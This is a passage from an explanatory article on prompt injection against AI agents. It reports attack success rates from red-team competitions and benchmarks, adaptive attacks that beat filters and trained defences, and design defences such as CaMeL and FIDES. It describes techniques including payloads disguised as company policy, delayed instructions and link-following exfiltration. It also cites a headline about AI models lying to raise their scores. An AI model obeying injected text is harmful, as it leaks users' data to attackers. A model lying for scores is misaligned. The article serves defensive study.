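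That competition tested older models. In March 2026 Gray Swan published results from another competition, on indirect injection, designed with British and American government institutes and with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Participants had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that at least one attack succeeded against each model. The accompanying paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from all three companies and both institutes.

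The failure of all 13 models is less alarming than it sounds, because they faced 272,000 attacks, an average of about 21,000 each. If one attack in 5,000 works and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 21,000 is over 98%. Competitions are good for finding out whether anyone can break a model. According to the American institute's account, published by NIST, they are valuable because participants develop new attacks, whereas a fixed list contains only old ones. The success rate per attempt is more useful for estimating what a single email is likely to achieve.

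### One attempt and many

Gray Swan turns attacks from its competitions into benchmarks, and AI companies report their models' results in system cards, their published reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes such a result, and Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the main figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar test. For slightly older Claude models, VentureBeat has reported results broken down by setting, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from November 2025.

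The newest results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the injection scores.

In the table, "added safeguards" means protections outside the model, such as filters. Figures for several attempts are the chance that at least one succeeds. A dash marks a missing figure or setting.

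| Model | Setting | Added safeguards | One attempt | Several attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan test with strong attacks | – | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | Off | 0% | 0% in 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | On | – | 57.1% in 200 | VentureBeat |
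| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | Off | 7.03% | – | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | On | 2.09% | – | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | – | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | – | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | Schneier |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 attacks | On | – | 8.5% in 15 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | – | – | 2.3% in 15 | iAfrica |
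| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | – | – | 94.3% in 15 | iAfrica |

The success rate for one attempt applies when many agents each read a stored text once. If 10,000 agents read a page and the attack works on 0.2% of them, the expected number of victims is 20, compared with 470 at Opus 4.5's rate of 4.7%. These estimates assume that all the agents run the same model in settings like those of the test. They also assume that the page's author can write attacks as good as those in the benchmark. Many attackers will do worse, since Gray Swan selects the benchmark's attacks from the work of hundreds of people.

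The figure for 15 attempts applies to an attacker who keeps trying the same victim. Dana's assistant, for example, could receive 15 different emails over a fortnight. If each attempt had a constant, independent 4.7% chance of success, attacks on Opus 4.5 should have succeeded in more than 99% of cases within 100 attempts. The observed figure was 63%, probably because some targets are easier to attack than others, as in Best-of-N jailbreaking.

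The setting can matter more than the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but when it operated a computer through the screen, more than one in six attacks succeeded on the first attempt. The later Opus 4.8 did worse in coding, with an attack success rate of 7.03%. This may be because its attacker was stronger. VentureBeat describes it as adaptive, meaning that it adjusts its attacks to the target. On Gray Swan's benchmark, first attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded only 0.5% of the time. A company choosing a model for a particular job would need a test of that job.

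Comparing models across different companies' cards is risky, even when the test has the same name. In Anthropic's card, attacks from the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. OpenAI reports 27.0% for the same model, possibly because the attacks or the model versions differed. Comparisons within a single card are safer, and both companies report a clear improvement. Opus 5's attack success rate is a little over a third of Opus 4.8's, and Astra's is a little under a third of Sol's.

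OpenAI's internal results look better than the outside ones. The company reports that the share of queries on which Astra withstood an indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra also withstood 99.99% of direct attempts to override the system prompt or the developer's instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern for GPT-5.6, which rarely failed on attacks typed into a chat but failed more often on attacks that arrived through tools and outside content.

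The attacks in these internal tests came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) presents it as a way to find them before release. OpenAI also used this approach in Astra's training, so some of Astra's high score may reflect practice against that style of attack. Gray Swan's 8.5% within 15 attempts is a better guide to how Astra fares against attacks that people invented.

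Browser agents, which read web pages and click on them for the user, have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection, by Anthropic's measurements. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment. Of all attacks against Opus 4.5, 8.0% succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that by July 2026, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

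Zero out of 129 is impressive, but a sample of that size can't rule out a small weakness. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would contain none about 5% of the time. Real websites may also differ from the test scenarios in ways that help an attacker.

*FrontierBreach*, a test from another vendor, PromptArmor, sets agents long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds and recommending trades. It reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor, whose business is AI security, also says that no other known benchmark has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. This conflicts with Gray Swan's tracker, in which attackers succeeded against Carbon 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. But in both tests, even the best models sometimes failed.

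Models now differ widely in how well they resist prompt injection. Within 15 attacks, attackers succeeded less than 3% of the time against Argon and Carbon, and slightly more often against Anthropic's models, but 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that builds its assistant on a model like Nemotron should expect a persistent attacker to succeed unless something outside the model blocks the resulting action. Attackers are also improving. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that they now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions.

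### Planted text and confirmed harm

Researchers carried out all the attacks on real products described so far, so the attacks show what an attacker could do but are not evidence of what criminals have done.

Hostile text on a live website is evidence of only the first of the six stages. Counting malicious pages is useful for measuring how many people are attempting attacks, but it doesn't show how many victims there are. The harm depends on how many agents read the text, how many of those obey it, and whether they have the permissions it relies on. If 1,000 pages contain hidden instructions to make a payment, but none of the agents that read them can make payments, no money is lost.

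The intention behind the text matters too. David C describes a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV so that a recruiter's AI system will approve it for interview. The recruiter may end up with the wrong shortlist, but nobody has stolen any data. A survey that counted this CV together with attempts to steal passwords would make the threat look larger and more uniform than it is.

Harm is hard to confirm because a successful injection can look like normal use. In EchoLeak, the employee would have seen an answer with a broken image, without the attacker's email among the sources. A lack of reported victims is therefore only weak evidence that there were none. An investigator would need a record of what entered the context and which actions followed. David C recommends keeping such records, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. He adds that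 failed tool calls may reveal an attacker still refining an attack.

Even with good records, it can be unclear what counts as an injection. In August, Willison (2026) corrected his description of an attack on a coding agent after a reader pointed out that the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website involved. The harm came from the environment the agent was working in, and Willison now calls it a "confused environment" attack. A scan for hidden instructions could miss such an attack.

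## Training models and filtering inputs against injection

Developers can lower *q*₂, the chance that a model obeys a hostile text, by training the model or by marking outside text in its context. They can also lower *q*₁, the chance that the model reads the text, by scanning documents first and removing suspicious ones. All three defences rely on a model to tell hostile text from ordinary text, so none works every time, and they fail far more often against attackers who have studied them.

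### Training a model to rank instructions by source

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then tool results such as emails and web pages. The method fine-tunes a model, or trains it further, on automatically generated examples (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*). The model learns to follow higher-ranked instructions and ignore lower-ranked ones that conflict with them.

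StruQ, also from 2024, puts instructions and data in separate parts of the context and marks the start of each with reserved tokens. The program deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an attacker can't use one in an email to open a new instruction section. The researchers fine-tune the model to respond only to the instruction part, even when the data contains other instructions. The layout resembles a parameterised query, but the model follows it only because of this training.

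SecAlign keeps the separate parts and trains on pairs of answers. Meta-SecAlign, an improved version that anyone can download, builds each training example like this:

1. Take an instruction and its data, such as a request to summarise a review and the review itself.
2. Insert an unrelated instruction at the beginning or end of the data.
3. Produce the wanted answer by giving the original model the first task without the insertion.
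4. Produce the unwanted answer by giving the original model only the inserted task.
5. Adjust the model so that, when it reads the data with the insertion, the wanted answer becomes more likely and the unwanted one less likely.

All this training teaches a model to ignore injections like those in its examples, but other injections may still work. The original tests of StruQ and SecAlign mainly used a single injected instruction, to print the word "Hacked". Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) retested both with a range of tasks in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*. They scored how well the model did the attacker's task from 0 to 1, and scored its ordinary work in the same way.

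| Version of Llama 3 8B | Ordinary tasks | Hand-written injection | GCG | GCG adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.65 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Both defences stopped most hand-written injections, but SecAlign lowered the model's score on ordinary tasks by about a quarter. The adapted version of GCG got around the deletion of reserved tokens by replacing them with the tokens that the model represents most similarly. On a second benchmark, which uses multiple-choice questions, this attack scored 0.88 against SecAlign. The GCG results come from only 50 cases on the first benchmark and 25 on the second, and the attack needs full access to the model.

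GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model that OpenAI trained with the instruction hierarchy, did worse. The hand-written injection alone scored 0.68 and 0.75 against it on the two benchmarks. OpenAI's current models fail far less often in the company's own tests. *IH-Challenge*, a 2026 training set cited in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), is meant to strengthen the instruction hierarchy in frontier models.

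Meta-SecAlign has similar gaps. *LocalAlign* (2026) reports that simple attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 1.44% of the time on a benchmark of general instructions, but 45.0% on a set of questions about research papers.

An attacker can also write a payload that instructs the assistant to wait for a later message before acting. In 2,002 simulated tasks, *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) found that Meta-SecAlign cut the success of immediate injections from 18.7% to zero, while 11.8% of the delayed ones still worked. By the time a delayed instruction takes effect, it is part of the conversation history, and the newest message is a harmless one from the user. Meta-SecAlign's training covered only single exchanges, so it included no delayed instructions.

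### Marking outside text in the context

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues introduced in 2024, requires no training. The program marks all outside text, for instance with a delimiter at each end or a special character between the words. The system prompt tells the model to treat marked text as information and never as instructions.

A stranger who knows the delimiter could type it into an email to make the marked section appear to end early. Ji and colleagues describe two methods that prevent this. One uses a new, unpredictable delimiter for each request, and the other uses tags calculated from a hash.

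But an attacker doesn't need to forge the marks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a common technique that presents the attacker's action as something the user's task requires. An email to Dana might claim that a new company policy requires her assistant to register an outside address before it opens an invoice. The marks correctly show that this claim came from outside, but the assistant has to use information from marked text to answer Dana's question, so it still has to judge whether the claim is true and relevant. The same technique works against prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of the request.

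### Filters and the base-rate problem

A filter, or detector, is a separate and usually much smaller model that reads each document or tool result before it enters the context. It outputs a score, and if that exceeds a threshold, the program either drops the text or stops the task and asks a person. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Filters are popular because a company can add one without changing the agent or its model.

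The difficulty is that malicious documents are rare. Suppose a company's assistants read 1,000,000 documents a day, of which 10 are malicious, and the filter catches 95% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. An average day looks like this:

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Documents read | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9.5 | About 10,000 |
| Let through | 0.5 | About 990,000 |

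The filter misses one attack every two days. If *m* is the share of documents that are malicious, *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*cm* / (*cm* + *f*(1 − *m*)).

In this example, about one alarm in 1,050 would be real. If each alarm took two minutes to check, the company would need 42 people checking alarms for eight hours a day. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 105,000. The company could instead drop every flagged document unread, but an agent that needs 20 harmless documents for a task would then lose at least one of them 18% of the time.

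Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect in *PIDS-Bench*. Their best detector scored above 0.98 on F1, a common measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. With nine harmless texts for every attack, 89.3% of its alarms were real, but with 999, only 7.0% were. Those figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.3%, close to the one in the example. Detectors that look for signs of hijacking in an agent's actions have the same problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one such detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the runs were attacks.

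False alarms are most common on harmless text about security. Shire and Kim's best detector flagged 31.4% of 872 such prompts from public collections. Many of these scored above 0.9, so a higher threshold would not have removed them. Adding 419 harmless security prompts to the detector's training cut false alarms from 48.1% to 0.1% on test prompts of the same kind, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. The researchers chose these prompts to be difficult, so false alarms would be less common in Dana's inbox, though perhaps not in the inbox of a colleague who handles phishing reports.

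The 95% catch rate in the example is also optimistic. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on tool results from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and on BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and code. The table shows the share of attacks that each of five detectors caught with the false-alarm rate set to 1%. The last column shows how many harmless AgentDojo tasks each would have stopped at its default threshold.

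| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | Harmless tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |

PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 full inputs from BIPIA, which probably explains its score there. On AgentDojo, it gave the highest possible score to a message that merely confirmed a password change. Horizon-Labs was trained on text formatted like an agent's tool results and did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training data, so a company should test one on its own agent's tool results before relying on it.

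Even Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of the harmless results on τ-bench, which would mean 7,000 false alarms a day in the example. At its AgentDojo catch rate, it would miss nearly two of the ten daily attacks. Liu used only fixed attacks from public benchmarks and notes that attackers who target a particular detector would get more attacks past it.

### Why one miss matters more for a single-request attack

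A filter that misses many attacks can still be useful when an attacker needs a long series of requests. Suppose a filter catches 1% of the questions someone sends to copy a model, and the operator suspends an account at the first catch. If each catch is independent, the attacker has a 37% chance of sending 100 questions without being caught, but about a 0.004% chance of sending 1,000. An operator worried about false alarms can wait for several catches from the same account before acting. The attacker can open new accounts, but each one takes time and effort.

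When the attack is a single email, the operator has one chance to catch it. A filter that catches 95% of malicious emails misses one in 20, and that one may be enough to steal a contract. An attacker who sends Dana 20 different emails has a 64% chance of getting at least one past the filter, if the outcomes are independent. Alarms on the others don't help much if each email came from a different address.

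These calculations treat each miss as random, but a filter normally gives the same text the same score every time. An attacker with a copy of the filter can rewrite a payload until it passes, and that payload will then pass the filter every time.

### Tests against attackers who know the defence

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defences in October 2025 with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers on most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked eight of the defences, including all the filters, with an automated search on 80 AgentDojo cases, in which a language model wrote payloads, received a score for each and revised the most promising ones. They attacked StruQ with a model they had trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its payloads worked. The table leaves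 out two defences against jailbreaks and one detector that they measured differently.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the context | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text | Over 90% each |
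| PIGuard | Filters text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. If the agent makes the same tool call with and without the user's request, MELON assumes that an injection caused it. A different attack found payloads that evade this check because they take effect only when the user's real request is present.

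The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat all 40 challenges, including some that the automated search had failed. On a subset that both attempted, people collectively succeeded every time, while the search succeeded 69% of the time.

These numbers show that an attacker with enough time and computing power can break each defence. They do not measure how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, because the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on resources and gave the search each filter's confidence score. A company's private filter would not normally reveal that score, but several of the filters are free to download, so an attacker can read the scores from their own copy.

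Other researchers have found the same pattern. Jia and colleagues tested Attention Tracker, which looks for signs that a model's attention has moved from the user's instruction to an injected one. On their first benchmark, it missed none of the hand-written injections but 66% to 96% of those adapted to the detector. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under test, and treats failure to repeat the key as a sign of injection. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) found that an attack designed for this check got past DataSentinel's specially trained model much more often than it got past the same model without that training.

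In March 2026, Yin, Geng and colleagues published *PISmith*, which trains a small attack model using only the outputs of the system it targets. They trained it on 100 examples from one dataset and tested it on 13 benchmarks against eight defences, with ten payloads per case. No defence both resisted the attacks and kept the model fully useful. An attacker can reuse such a model on new tasks, so the training effort per victim falls as the number of victims grows.

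### Training against stronger attacks

Nasr and colleagues argued that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't produce a robust model, and that researchers would have to generate strong new attacks during training. Chen, Peng and colleagues did this in *SecPO* (October 2026). While training a model, they used a second model to improve injections against it, then trained on the strongest of up to 240 candidates.

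They also changed the formula that Meta-SecAlign uses to learn from pairs of answers. That formula, direct preference optimisation (DPO), measures how far the odds of the wanted answer over the unwanted one have risen above those of a reference model. The training loss for each example is

−log σ(*m*), with *m* = *β* × (log *O*₁ − log *O*₀),

where *O*₁ is the odds in the model under training, *O*₀ is the odds in the reference model, and *β* is a constant. The function σ turns *m* into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss shrinks as *m* grows. In Meta-SecAlign, *O*₀ comes from the original, undefended model as it reads the injected text. Chen and colleagues take *O*₀ from the same model as it reads the clean text, because a fully secure model would respond to both in the same way.

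Suppose the undefended model prefers the unwanted answer by nine to one when it reads an injected text, and training reverses those odds. Under DPO, this is an 81-fold improvement, so with *β* set to 1, the example has a weight of only 1/82 in the next update, even though the unwanted answer still has a tenth of the pair's probability. SecPO uses the undefended model's odds on clean text as its reference. If those odds favour the wanted answer by 999 to one, the trained model is still short of them by a factor of 111. The example keeps a weight of 111/112, so training continues to correct the model.

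Chen and colleagues applied both changes to an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, and gave the search attack from Nasr and colleagues 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task. At least one attempt succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. Across three kinds of adaptive attack, the highest success rate was 13.3% for the modified model and 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. The modified model did about as well as the original on nine benchmarks of ordinary work, so it seems to avoid the loss of usefulness that Jia and colleagues found in SecAlign.

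The result needs independent confirmation because the team includes developers of StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, and other researchers have had little time to attack the new model. The main tests also assume that attackers can't see the model's internals, although its developers have released them. The developers argue that attacks that use this access produce gibberish that a simple filter can catch. Their definition of prompt injection covers only cases where the program knows which text is untrusted and the model should follow no instructions in that text. It would exclude Dana's request to follow a supplier's steps for returning damaged stock.

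### What a lower success rate is worth

A defence that lowers *p* without reaching zero still reduces harm. Suppose 10,000 agents read a hostile page and each has a 2% chance of obeying it, so that 200 are expected to be compromised. A filter with an independent 95% chance of catching the text at each reading would reduce that to ten. It would prevent none of these compromises if the attacker had made sure the text could pass the filter, but many attackers won't do that work. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks, as one limited part of a wider defence.

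Ji and colleagues go further and defend testing with fixed templates, because real attackers usually have little computing power and little knowledge of the system they target. This is probably true of most attackers today, but the argument becomes less convincing as trained attack models spread. Their own experiments also show that a little knowledge can help an attacker a lot. They studied why defences failed and, without any automated search, designed an attack on the models that check for injections. This attack raised the success rate nearly fivefold against some defences.

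Recent models have also become much harder to hijack. In Chen and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as secure as their new model, and the best current models resist more than 99% of first attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. An attacker therefore needs more skill, more attempts or more victims than a year ago. If the attacker has to make those attempts on the real system, a rate limit adds some delay, but the example bucket would still allow 800 attempts in only 79 minutes.

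Persistent attackers can still get past defences that rely only on a model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with default safety settings, each revealed all the secrets. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easiest to write when the developer knows exactly what must be kept secret. For Dana's assistant, the same contract may be fine to send to her lawyer but harmful to send to a stranger, so the check would also need rules about who may receive it.

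## Restricting what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text

Training and filters lower the chance that a model reads a hostile text and obeys it. They do not change *q*₃, the chance that the resulting action goes through. A developer who works on *q*₃ assumes that an injection will sometimes succeed, and designs the surrounding program so that a hijacked model can do little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

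Willison advises against deploying a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage, even though recent models are very hard to hijack, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. In June 2026, he described a public challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts by email to get a secret out of an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody succeeded. But even if the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.05%, or five successful attacks if 10,000 agents were each attacked once.

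### Permissions, sandboxes and outgoing connections

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions it needs for its work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that an agent never have more access than its user, and less wherever possible. Dana can delete mail, open personnel files and write to anyone, but an assistant that only answers questions about invoices doesn't need to do any of these things. If it can't send email, the attempt to steal the contract fails when the model tries to send the message.

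Permissions can also change from task to task. With a tool filter, the model reads only the user's request before choosing which tools the task needs, and the program disables the rest. This helps less when the task needs powerful tools. If Dana asks her assistant to reply to a supplier, the program has to leave both reading and sending enabled.

A sandbox limits a program to the files, other programs and network addresses that its operator allows. Willison's "confused environment" case shows why one is useful. The security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in its auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions instead of the user. The agent unpacked an archive and ran ordinary-looking code, which loaded a malicious file from the archive. Rehberger claims the attack works 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried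 to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Rehberger recommends running such agents in a container or virtual machine, restricting their outgoing connections, and keeping passwords, keys and personal folders out of their reach.

The security company Sophos points out that users often have to enable sandboxes themselves. The documentation for the agent OpenClaw describes its sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary", though it limits which files and processes the agent can reach.

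Restrictions on outgoing connections can also have gaps, as EchoLeak showed. Anthropic let Claude's page-opening tool visit only addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. This stopped a model from adding a secret to an address, as in EchoLeak, but the model could still reveal one through the links it chose to follow. Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a message asking AI assistants to spell out their user's name by following the links. He learned the user's name, home city and employer from the sequence of visits. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has opened.

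### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a quick way to find dangerous combinations of permissions. Within one session, an agent working without human supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

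Dana's assistant has all three. Its developer could remove A by letting it read only mail from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment with no real data. The developer could restrict C by allowing messages only to trusted recipients, or by having a person check each draft. An agent may also change its permissions partway through a session. For example, it could research a topic on the web and then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

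The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but C also covers actions that don't leak data. An agent that reads invoices and pays them from the company's account breaks the rule even if no confidential file leaves the company.

An agent that follows the rule can still cause harm. An assistant with only A and B can still tell Dana the wrong bank account number, and she may then make the payment herself. Meta lists misinformation in an answer among the harms that the rule does not cover, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. Treating the supplier as a trusted sender also means trusting its account, which an intruder may have taken over.

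### Six designs for a restricted agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that limit what outside text can influence.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads outside text, and the program allows no others | Change the content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
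| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no, for the program to combine | Get one document wrongly included or left out |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools without seeing outside text, while another reads that text but has no tools | Alter the text that the reading model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and passes outside text to a model without tools | Alter the values that pass through the program |
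| Context minimisation | The program deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query, but not how the model words the answer |

Context minimisation is mainly for direct injection. The other designs deal mostly with text from outsiders.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that fixing an email assistant's plan in advance would make it only slightly less useful, because its choice of actions should seldom depend on what a stranger has written. If Dana asks the assistant to send today's schedule to her manager, the fixed plan is to read her calendar and email only her manager. A malicious calendar entry can still alter the content of the message, though it can't add a recipient.

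A reply to the attacker is more dangerous because the plan then includes a message to the attacker's address, and an injection could fill that message with confidential details, perhaps encoded in invisible characters. Separating the two models does not prevent this if the reading model has seen those details and drafts the reply. A program can block such a message only if it tracks where each part of the text came from and who may see it, as CaMeL and FIDES do.

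### CaMeL: a program written before the email arrives

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, dates from 2025 and combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute designs with a record of where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, describes the parts. They work together as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that will carry it out.
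2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. Where the program needs a fact from outside text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter stores the value in a variable with tags, called capabilities, that record its origin.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that examines the call, its inputs and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

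If Dana asks whether anyone has written about paper prices, the program searches the inbox, has the quarantined model extract the relevant facts, and shows them to her. The program contains no instruction to fetch a contract or send an email, and the stranger's payload can't add one.

The policies matter when the program sends something. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such agents, gives an example in which an assistant answers an email with a fixed meeting reminder. The quarantined model finds the sender's address in the email, and the program sends the reminder only if no untrusted text has influenced the reminder's subject or body. An injection might change the address, but the attacker would receive only a meeting reminder.

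The planning model has to write code for results it has not seen, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and adapt. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that developers first had to add the exact format of each tool's output to the tool's description. The researchers regard this as modest, one-time work, but CaMeL also needs a model that can write the program. *CapLite* (2026), which presents a defence designed for small models, reports a Slack task on which CaMeL made 30 calls to a very small model without running any tools. Another small model returned no code.

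### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels every piece of data an agent handles. FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, so the model can choose its next step after each result. A taint label marks data that an untrusted source may have influenced. Information-flow control uses rules enforced outside the model to limit which labelled data may influence which actions.

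A FIDES label has two parts: whether the data is trusted, and who may read it. When the program combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both were, and

readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*),

which means that only people allowed to read both may read the result. Suppose Dana, her colleague Omar and the paper supplier may read the contract, while only Dana and the stranger may read the stranger's email. A text that draws on both may go only to Dana.

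Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a model's output, so the output gets the combined label of everything in the context. One untrusted email would therefore taint the rest of the session and block many legitimate actions. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's context where it can. With the stranger's payload in Dana's inbox, a run would go like this:

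1. Dana asks whether anyone has written about paper prices. The program labels her request as trusted, so the context is trusted too.
2. The planning model calls the inbox search. The program labels the body of the stranger's email as untrusted, with Dana and the stranger as its readers.
3. The program stores the body in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
4. The planning model asks a quarantined model what the email says about prices. The quarantined model reads the payload and may obey it, but it has no tools. It returns some text, which the program stores in a new untrusted variable.
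5. The planning model finishes its answer with the name of that variable, and the program inserts the text for Dana to read.

No model with tools has read the payload, so none has requested the contract. But some tasks require the planning model to read a text before it can decide what to do, and FIDES lets it reveal the contents of a variable. Suppose it reveals the stranger's email and obeys the payload:

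1. The context becomes untrusted as soon as the email enters it.
2. The model fetches the contract, which it may do because Dana has access to it. Only Dana may now read text based on the whole context.
3. The model requests an email to the stranger with the contract in it. In the researchers' tests, FIDES allows an email if every recipient may read its contents, or if the context is trusted. Neither is true here, so the program refuses.

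Even though the payload has completely taken over the model, the contract is not sent out. For this action *q*₃ is zero, provided that the labels and the policy are correct.

FIDES can also let a small amount of untrusted information influence a decision. If Dana wants the assistant to add any meeting request to her calendar, the program can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, which leaves little room for an instruction. A policy can then allow the assistant to act on the restricted answer, even if it would reject free text.

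### Results on AgentDojo

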